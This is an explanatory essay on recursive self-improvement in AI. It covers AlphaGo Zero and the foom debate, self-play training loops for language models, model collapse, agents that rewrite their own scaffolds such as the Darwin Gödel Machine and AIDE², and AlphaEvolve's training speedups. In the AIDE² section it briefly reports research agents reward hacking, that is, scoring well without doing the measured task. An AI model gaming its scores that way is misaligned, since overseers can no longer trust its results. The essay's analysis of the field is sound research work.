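Self-play improved AlphaGo Zero's weights, and so its play, but the rules of Go, the search procedure, the training formula and the network design stayed as DeepMind's researchers had set them. When the researchers trained four networks on the same games, switching to a newer type, the residual network, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks of earlier versions into one added around another 600. Together, those gains equal most of the Elo gap between AlphaGo Lee and the finished AlphaGo Zero. They came from people, because being good at Go doesn't help a program design neural networks.

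Silver, Hubert and colleagues then simplified the loop and applied it to three games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won 55 percent of its games against the best one so far. The new program, AlphaZero, continually updated a single network. It passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of a nine-hour run, and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, after two hours of a twelve-hour run. These times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips playing the training games. AlphaZero's chess rating also levelled off during training, although frequent draws between strong players compress the Elo scale and may exaggerate the effect.

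AlphaZero learned each game in a separate run that started from random weights, using the same algorithm and network design and almost the same settings. Mastering chess therefore made it no better at learning shogi. Although its play improved enormously, it did not meet Yampolskiy's standard of getting better at getting better.

Some researchers still count training on self-generated data as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Genewein and colleagues call improvement through better code and designs "genetic" RSI, and improvement through accumulated data "memetic" RSI, by analogy with human genes and culture. They use AlphaZero, whose genetic setup was fixed, to illustrate the principle behind memetic RSI. The distinction is useful because it identifies which part of the system changed. But AlphaZero's games never changed how it learned, whereas human culture has also changed how people learn,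 for instance through schools and writing.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from October 2017, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to be arguing that AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies, which would stop any single project from leaping ahead. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessors, and played better. In about two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them.

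Yudkowsky did not call this recursive self-improvement. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get something that looks like foom, the debaters' word for a sudden, runaway rise in ability. He attributed the speed to improvements and simplifications in the architecture, which people made.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought that doing most of the world's work would take very complicated combinations of such tools, and that finding another didn't show that a small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

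He was right that a Go program couldn't settle a question about breadth. But he seems to have conceded too little, because the program showed that an AI could do without accumulated human knowledge in at least one very hard domain. Neither man attributed the progress to a program improving its own design. Forecasters therefore can't conclude that recursion caused a jump in ability just because the jump was sudden.

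### Language models that set their own problems

The rules of Go always determine a winner, but, as *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, language tasks often lack any reliable automatic check. Attempts to copy AlphaZero with language models have therefore concentrated on programming and mathematics.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one model two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it has to find the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answer. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Otherwise its reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, so a problem solved one time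 in eight earns 0.875. The proposer should therefore keep producing problems that are hard but solvable as the solver improves.

This training raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, with a 14-billion-weight model improving by 13.2 points and a 3-billion-weight model by 5.7. On tests close to the training tasks, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the other two kept improving after 200 training steps. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

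The proposer is the part of Absolute Zero that might make it recursive, because a model that became better at setting problems would in effect become a better teacher of itself. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes a run that isolates this contribution by training only the solver. That raised the average coding score from 46.6 to 55.0, while training the proposer as well raised it to 56.9. In mathematics, training only the solver did slightly better, at 48.0 against 47.7. Learning to set problems therefore added about two of the ten points gained in coding and nothing in mathematics. The comparison relies on a single solver-only run, and the proposer still changed somewhat in that run because the two roles share weights. Even so, most of the gain came from practice with a Python checker.

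*CompassPlay* then changed the proposer's reward to favour problems that push the weights in the same direction as practice on 32 human-written mathematics problems. This added 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the same kind of reward backfired. The proposer could see the theorem that its problems were supposed to resemble, and by round 75 about 96 percent of its usable problems were near-copies of that theorem. The researchers had to change the reward again to discourage copying. People made both changes to the learning method, and the loop had no way to make them.

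### Where the gains stop

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has its solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct, without using Python. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the answers agree. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-weight model trained this way fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five. The paper's own variant, which is designed to keep the questions more varied, improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6.

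Five rounds were too few to judge these self-training loops. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six loops, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, for fifteen rounds each. Performance in all six rose, levelled off and then declined. For one R-Zero run, they also measured how many different correct solutions the model found in eight attempts at each of 500 problems.

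| Round | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Just before the peak, each round added only about 0.7 points. Afterwards the model increasingly repeated a small set of solutions, and by round 15 it failed on many problems it could previously solve.

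Wang and colleagues explain the decline by how much new material each round contains. They train a small separate model on the questions and answers of one round and measure how badly it predicts those of the next. If L(D) is its average prediction error per token, or word fragment, on a set of data D, then the "learnable information gain" of round t is

C(t) = L(D(t)) − L(D(t−1))

A value near zero means that the new round closely resembles the last one, so the model is training on what it has already learned. In the R-Zero run this happened at round three, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six loops the measure fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping at the warning instead of continuing raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3. The measure works well as a warning but is an incomplete measure of learning, since random gibberish would also be hard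 to predict.

Adding outside data after the loop had stalled helped restart progress, raising the average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points under the researchers' full method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar examples. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, reached a similar diagnosis from a coding experiment. They recommend having the model's roles strengthen one another in turn, expanding the model or its computing budget, and bringing in new material from outside the loop. Larger budgets and outside material may keep a loop going, but progress that depends on them isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

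### The longest-running counterexample

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a loop improving for 200 rounds. One model, the solver, tries to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, a second model, the conjecturer, writes an easier, related problem as a stepping stone. A third model, the guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a measure of difficulty like the one in Absolute Zero.

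The guide was essential. It kept the conjecturer's problems close to the originals in style. Without it, the conjecturer learned to write convoluted, unhelpfully hard statements, and over 80 percent of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-weight model could in four attempts at each.

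That comparison favours the small model, because it made eight attempts at each theorem in every round, or about 1,600 in all, and kept credit for any theorem it had ever proved. A more informative comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which practises on the same theorems without the invented problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play would eventually solve 7 percent more theorems than this method, and it passed the method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. So the problems the model invented helped it prove theorems it would otherwise have missed.

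The estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped curve, which assumes that self-play has a ceiling as well. People also did much of the work that kept the loop working well. They read generated problems during a long test run, identified their flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to fix them. The guide received no further training once the loop began. The loop lasted because its standards stayed fixed while the solver and conjecturer changed, which is good engineering but makes the loop less recursive.

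### Why checking matters

STaR, a method from 2022, uses a simpler loop built on existing problems with known answers. A model writes out its reasoning on each problem, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. Self-Rewarding Language Models, from 2024, replaces the known answers with the model's own judgement, so the same model writes the responses and scores them.

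These loops depend on a gap between generating and verifying. Checking a completed sudoku takes seconds, while solving one may take half an hour. If a model can recognise good answers more reliably than it can produce them, it can sort its own attempts and learn from the better ones. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability p, and that a checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the fraction that are correct is

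q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, filtering its answers with a perfect answer key leaves only correct ones to train on. With a checker that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, half the accepted answers are correct, five times the original rate. If the checker accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, still only 10 percent of the accepted answers are correct, so filtering achieves nothing. If it accepts wrong answers more readily, training makes the model worse.

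An outside check is valuable because it adds information the weights didn't already contain, namely whether a particular answer is correct. A model that judges itself tends to repeat its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe work showing that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour the errors it is surest about. They also report an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55 percent, and the revisions became rewording. Adding one outside check in the third round increased the changes again.

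In AlphaGo Zero, the tree search maintained this gap. Without search, the finished network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. The search could therefore still supply better moves for the network to learn from than it would have chosen itself, and the rules of the game ensured that the results were correct.

Some loops improve without any outside check. Chen and colleagues cite a method that makes a model better at programming by training it on its own samples, without testing whether the code works. This probably makes the model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, although nobody knows where such gains stop. A sound check also doesn't guarantee success. In another study they describe, models were trained on code with a real pass-or-fail test, and their performance improved and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero. If a model never solves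 a problem, even a perfect checker has no correct attempt to select, so progress on that problem has to come from easier problems or from outside the loop.

### Model collapse

Models can also deteriorate when they train on their own output without selecting the good parts. Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output first lose the rare parts of the data and eventually degenerate, a process called model collapse. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular bird, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. In that case the successor never learns about the bird, and neither do models trained only on the successor's output.

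The remedy that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed the same year is to keep the original data and add the generated data to it. A toy example shows why this works. Suppose you estimate the average height in a country from 100 people, generate 100 artificial heights around your estimate, and take a new estimate from those. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh random error of the same size. After 100 generations the variance of the error, its average squared size, is 100 times what it was at the start. If you keep every batch instead, the second batch is half of the data, the third is a third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The variance then grows in proportion to

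1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow, so keeping the real data stops the error from growing without limit. But the error also never falls below its starting value of 1, because artificial heights add no information about real people. A loop can therefore avoid collapse without making progress.

Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is in practice. Chen and colleagues describe a theoretical argument that a loop must degenerate if its share of outside information shrinks towards zero, as well as work that treats collapse as an engineering problem with known fixes. They conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to be purely closed, and that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. Genewein and colleagues add that a model can use extra computation to improve its output before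 its successor trains on it, as AlphaZero did with its search. They think this could become a significant source of training data when millions of people use a model every day.

The fifteen-round declines of 2026 show that filtering doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Those loops selected their training data, and some had reliable checks, but the variety of solutions in the R-Zero run still fell by almost half after the peak.

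### Can such a loop create capability by itself?

Training loops like self-play can produce knowledge that people did not put into them. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of Go, a learning method and a great deal of computation. It began with random moves, became stronger than any human player, and ended up choosing corner sequences that professionals had never known. In a sense the rules already determine the best moves, just as axioms determine which theorems follow from them, but it would be odd to say that mathematicians create no knowledge when they prove those theorems.

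The theorem-proving loop is a more modest counterexample for language models, since it solved problems that ordinary training on the same theorems had missed. The R-Zero run also offers a little evidence. Up to round four, the model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight tries, so the early gains didn't come only from greater consistency. These gains were small, and later training reversed them.

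A loop of this kind can create capability as long as it has a check that can tell better outputs from worse ones and a supply of problems the model can still learn from. Progress stops when either runs out. Go supplies both for a very long time, because the rules always determine who won and the opponent improves along with the player. Language models have both mainly in programming and formal mathematics. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* and found that 69 percent relied on targets that a machine can check, such as tests or answer keys. Most published self-play experiments use small models, and AI companies reveal little about their own loops, so the largest loops may keep producing gains for longer.

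### What would make these loops recursive

Either kind of loop would become recursive if its output improved the way it learns. AlphaGo Zero would have qualified if playing Go had led it to invent the residual network, and if the new network had then helped it to find the next design. A language model is better placed to do this because it can practise programming by self-play, and people build training systems by programming. In *CompassPlay*, people wrote a better version of Absolute Zero. The loop would have been recursive if a model trained with Absolute Zero had written that version, and a model trained with the new version had then written a better one still.

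The loop could also improve its own evaluator. Self-Rewarding Language Models already does this in a limited way, because training changes the same weights that judge the answers. Chen and colleagues call it the first widely noted case of a genuinely recursive training loop. In the formula above, a better judge raises q, which gives a better model, which may be a better judge. Whether this compounds depends on how much of each gain in writing answers carries over into judging them. If the judge's scores become less accurate, the model will get better at the wrong thing. Researchers have started to train the evaluator itself, but Chen and colleagues say it is still unclear whether that removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

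Some existing systems improve part of their own learning process. The conjecturer in the theorem-proving loop learns to write better problems, and when Bailey and colleagues stopped training it, the solver soon learned all it could from the problems. Training the conjecturer therefore helped sustain the solver's learning. They did not try letting the guide change along with the solver. Tan and colleagues go further with a system in which a model can revise how it proposes changes to its data, scaffold and weights, and the order in which it makes them, but cannot change the evaluator. They built it because, in the systems they surveyed, the procedure for making improvements was almost always a fixed program.

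Researchers could test whether such a loop has become better at learning. They would pair the problem-setter or judge from the end of a long run with a fresh copy of the original model, and see whether that copy learns faster than the first one did. If it did, that would show that the loop had improved its own teaching once. To show that the improvement compounds, they would have to repeat the process with the problem-setter or judge from each new run and find continued gains over several runs.

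## Do agents that rewrite their own code count?

A coding agent is a program, so it can edit its own source code like any other code. Several research systems have done this since 2023. They fit the definition of RSI as a system that rewrites itself, at least for the part that is ordinary code. It is harder to establish whether they meet Yampolskiy's standard of getting better at getting better, because an agent can become much better at fixing bugs without becoming better at redesigning agents. One experiment from 2025 suggests that the ability to redesign agents also improved somewhat. A more direct test in 2026 was inconclusive, and nobody has shown that such gains compound.

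### Scaffolds, weights and improvers

Suppose an agent can edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it keeps making mistakes in long ones. It could add a tool to its scaffold that replaces a single line. The new tool works the next time the agent runs, and a person can read the change and undo it. Changing the agent's weights takes a training run, and nobody can read the new weights the way they can read code.

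Both kinds of change have drawbacks. Tan and colleagues point out that a model has to reread additions to its scaffold every time it runs, while training can damage skills the model already had. But training can also improve a system beyond what scaffold edits alone achieve. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review of the field, describes a system called SIA that can change its scaffold or its weights. When classifying Chinese legal cases, it got stuck at 50 percent while it edited only the scaffold, and reached 70 percent once it also trained the weights. Its developers measured this on the same tasks the system had practised on, so the gain may not carry over to others.

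Most self-rewriting agents leave the model frozen and edit only the scaffold. It matters a great deal whether these edits make the agent better at its tasks or better at improving itself. For example, a tool for running tests may help the agent fix more bugs, and it may also help the agent make its next change to itself. A rising bug-fixing score doesn't show whether the second effect occurred. Researchers can test for it by comparing a version of the system in which the improved agent makes the later edits with one in which the original agent makes them all.

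### STOP, an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program that they called an improver. It takes a goal u, a solution s, which is itself a piece of code, and a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them against u and returns the best. Since the improver is also a piece of code, the researchers could hand it its own code as the solution:

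I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds. The goal û scores an improver by how much it improves programs for some ordinary task on average. In the main experiment, the task was to find a hidden rule from examples, some of which were mislabeled.

With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use search strategies such as keeping several of the best attempts and developing each further. One of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, also beat the original on five tasks that had not been used to improve it. It raised the score on one type of logic puzzle from 21 to 75 percent, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it reached only 22.1 percent against 20.6.

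The improver got better at improving other programs, but it is less clear whether it got better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can do well on ordinary tasks without being good at optimising itself. The two baselines they added worked on the task directly, so neither shows how far the original improver would have got if it had done all the rewriting.

"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" describes a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code, but calls this "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself never changes. The program's average score rose over successive rewrites with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, where only 3 of 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3 percent. Whether the rewrites helped therefore depended on a model that the program could not change. These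 models are long obsolete, but most later systems still revise the scaffold around a frozen model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about a practical agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test and borrowed from evolution the idea of keeping many variants.

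The run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, began with a single agent that used a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then produced 80 new agents. For each one, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a task that the parent had failed and described one general improvement. The parent edited its own code to make that improvement, producing a child. The child attempted ten programming tasks, then fifty more if it could still edit code, and another 140 if it looked like one of the best so far. Every child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

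The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solved half the tasks and had four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30 percent but had no children gets 0.12. The formula therefore gives neglected agents a chance, and this paid off, since the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored below their own parents.

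That agent solved 50 percent of the problems, compared with 20 percent for the first one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

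Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller sample of tasks they used during the runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

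Comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent makes every edit separates gains in the improver from gains in the product. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench with an improver that never changed. The full system gained 30, and the extra 11 points are the best evidence from any of these systems that the improver itself improved. The share of new agents that could still edit code also suggests this, at 51 percent in the full system and 33 percent when the original agent made the edits.

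This evidence has limits. On 200 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent. The full system also cost about twice as much to run as the version with a fixed improver, and some of its gains came from agents that spent more on each task, such as by trying several times. The design also fixed much of the improver. The agents couldn't change how the system chose parents, and o1 always decided what needed improving, so the only part of the improver that could get better was the agents' skill at carrying out o1's suggestions.

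The discoveries also transferred unevenly between models. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19 percent in the original scaffold. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Some of its changes had probably fixed weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

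Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. With a fixed improver, the gains tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, but the experiment did not test whether its later agents improved faster than its early ones.

Later systems address some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by how well whole lines of their descendants perform. This is closer to what a recursive system needs, because an agent that programs well may still produce poor successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that improvements in Hyperagents, such as better memory storage, helped in later runs and on other tasks, but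 that the system could not edit the scoring code.

Others have repeated the simpler exercise of letting an agent tune a scaffold. The same blog post describes an agent that worked for 17 hours, at a cost of about $50, and raised Kimi K3's score on a benchmark of command-line work from 69 tasks out of 89 to 79. But across 111 runs of HarnessOpt-Bench, which scores such edits on hidden tasks, the results varied sharply with the model and the task. Both exercises measured how well the edited agent performed, but not whether it had become better at finding the next edit.

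### AlphaEvolve and one percent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, changed how a model is trained, which none of these scaffold edits did. It keeps a collection of programs, has Gemini models propose changes to them, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. Google applied it to the software that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which the chips do in smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block size. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made the multiplication 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

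The first number shrinks to the second because the operation is a small part of the whole. If it runs 23 percent faster, it takes 1/1.23, or 81 percent, of its former time, which saves 19 percent. If f is the share of training time that the operation used to take, then

0.19 × f = 0.01

so f is about 5 percent. This also limits what can follow. Even if AlphaEvolve made the operation instantaneous, training would get only about another 4 percent shorter. To go further, it would have to find gains elsewhere.

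A 1 percent saving adds very little to the next round. Suppose, generously, that Google spends all the saved time on research and that discoveries rise in proportion. A second round that would have found another 1 percent now finds 1.01 percent. Each gain causes a further gain about a hundredth as large, so k, the term Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors, is about 0.01. Ordinary progress is also much faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1 percent improvement arrives about every three days.

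A hundred separate cuts of 1 percent would together make training 2.7 times as efficient, which is nearly a year's progress at the current rate. A system that found a hundred every year would greatly speed up AI development, but this would still be AI-assisted progress if each cut were as hard to find as the last and people had to keep supplying new targets. It would be recursive in the stronger sense only if the savings helped AlphaEvolve find more savings.

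So far, AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini has done little to improve AlphaEvolve itself. A Gemini model that costs 1 percent less to train isn't a better programmer, and AlphaEvolve gets better mainly when Google gives it a better Gemini, which improves for many other reasons. The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. It did in days what had taken them months, so they could work on something else. But the first version of AlphaEvolve would have saved them that time even if it had never improved.

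A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing fast temporary storage in two days, work that had previously taken months. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the training gain has grown or shrunk from the initial 1 percent.

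### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much smaller loop that anyone with a suitable graphics chip can run. An agent edits the single file that defines and trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the prediction has improved and discards it otherwise. Karpathy said in his announcement, reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* on Garry's List, that the agent searches over the network's design, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and all the numerical settings.

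The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes worth keeping. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the improvements also held on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11 percent, or roughly 0.6 percent per change. Only about 3 percent of the experiments succeeded, but the agent made up for this by working quickly and without a break. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take 58 hours one after another. The company Prime Intellect later scaled the same loop up to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

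This is a clear case of AI improving AI training, but the agent improved only the model it was training, not itself. The agent used a far more capable model than the one it was training, which was at the level of GPT-2 and couldn't do research. Only people edited the agent's instructions, which were in a separate file. The agent's discoveries could improve a future research agent if a company used them to train a frontier model, and the test on a deeper model suggests that some might still work at a larger scale. But that test only doubled the depth of a tiny model, which left it many thousands of times smaller than a frontier one.

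Karpathy also suggested comparing how much progress different agents and prompts make. Someone who did that systematically, and let an AI rewrite the agent after each comparison, would be improving the agent that does the research instead of the model it works on.

### Research agents that improve research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², built at the company Weco AI. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, a measure of success and a fixed dollar budget, and tries to improve the code. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. In the outer loop, a second agent reads how earlier research agents performed and rewrites the best one. AIDE² keeps the rewritten agent only if its average score on hidden data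 beats the previous best.

Because AIDE² fixes the budget, higher scores can't be explained by higher spending, as they could be in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent can make more attempts only by using less of the budget on each one.

The first research agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco agent. The agent in the outer loop was Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years and which also served as the baseline. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which AIDE² accepted seven. The research agent's score on the hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built baseline's 0.749. This was the most successful of three complete runs, and the other two produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

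Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench of machine-learning research problems, while WeatherBench 2 involves improving a weather-forecasting model. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
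|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Best after 47 rewrites | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Best after 85 rewrites | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The improvements clearly carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection. The later agents also did less reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent on a separate set of tasks. But most of the gains came early. AIDE² accepted five of the seven rewrites within the first 47 proposals, and after that only ALE-Bench improved noticeably, by less than half as much as before. Two checkpoints from one run can't establish a trend, but they fit shrinking gains better than growing ones.

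The final agent mixes good ideas with clutter. It spreads its effort over five approaches instead of always refining the current best solution, and it summarises its history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. It also has an elaborate rule for avoiding lucky scores, but the rule never changed a choice. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that failed a whole task whenever one test case failed. Some of the rise in the hidden score may therefore come from better measurement, but that can't explain the results on the four outside benchmarks.

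Improving the scaffold can raise scores as much as using a better model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both. If stronger models benefit less from improved scaffolds, some of these gains will disappear when the next model is released.

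Srikanth and colleagues call the main run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the same human-built agent did all the editing. The run therefore corresponds to the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent makes every edit, and the run's seven improvements were to the agent being edited. That agent is a research agent, so it could plausibly improve agents, but it never had to improve one like itself during the run.

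Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in an "ignition test". They put the best agent after 47 rewrites in the outer loop, where it had 50 attempts to improve a copy of itself. For comparison, they gave the human-built agent 50 attempts to improve the same copy. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. That difference would be important if it were real, but each agent had only three runs and the results varied a lot between them, so the researchers consider the test inconclusive.

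The improved agent had clearly beaten the human-built one at optimisation contests and at least matched it on the other three benchmarks. If skill at research fully carried over to improving research agents, it should have had an advantage in the outer loop too. Either the advantage was too small to see in three runs, or rewriting an agent takes abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. More runs could distinguish these possibilities, but Srikanth and colleagues judged them too expensive, since every proposed agent must work through all the research tasks before it gets a score.

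## Do engineers using coding assistants count?

Engineers at Anthropic use Claude to write much of the code for the next Claude. Whether this counts as RSI under any but the broadest definition depends on how much it speeds up the company's progress. AI companies mostly publish figures on other things, such as how much code their engineers produce and how heavily they use agents. Independent studies have found smaller gains, though mostly among people outside these companies.

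### What Anthropic measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only production software. That figure is also fairly cautious, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the remaining code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI writes roughly 80 percent of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

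These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much time it saved. If an engineer spends an hour explaining and checking a function that would have taken an hour to write, Claude has written the whole function but saved the engineer no time.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere the same essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures quantity over quality. Engineers have little reason to pad their code, since the company doesn't reward them for writing more lines, but an agent may still use 300 lines where a person would have used 100.

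Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time, which it had presumably judged to be more than they were worth.

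In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

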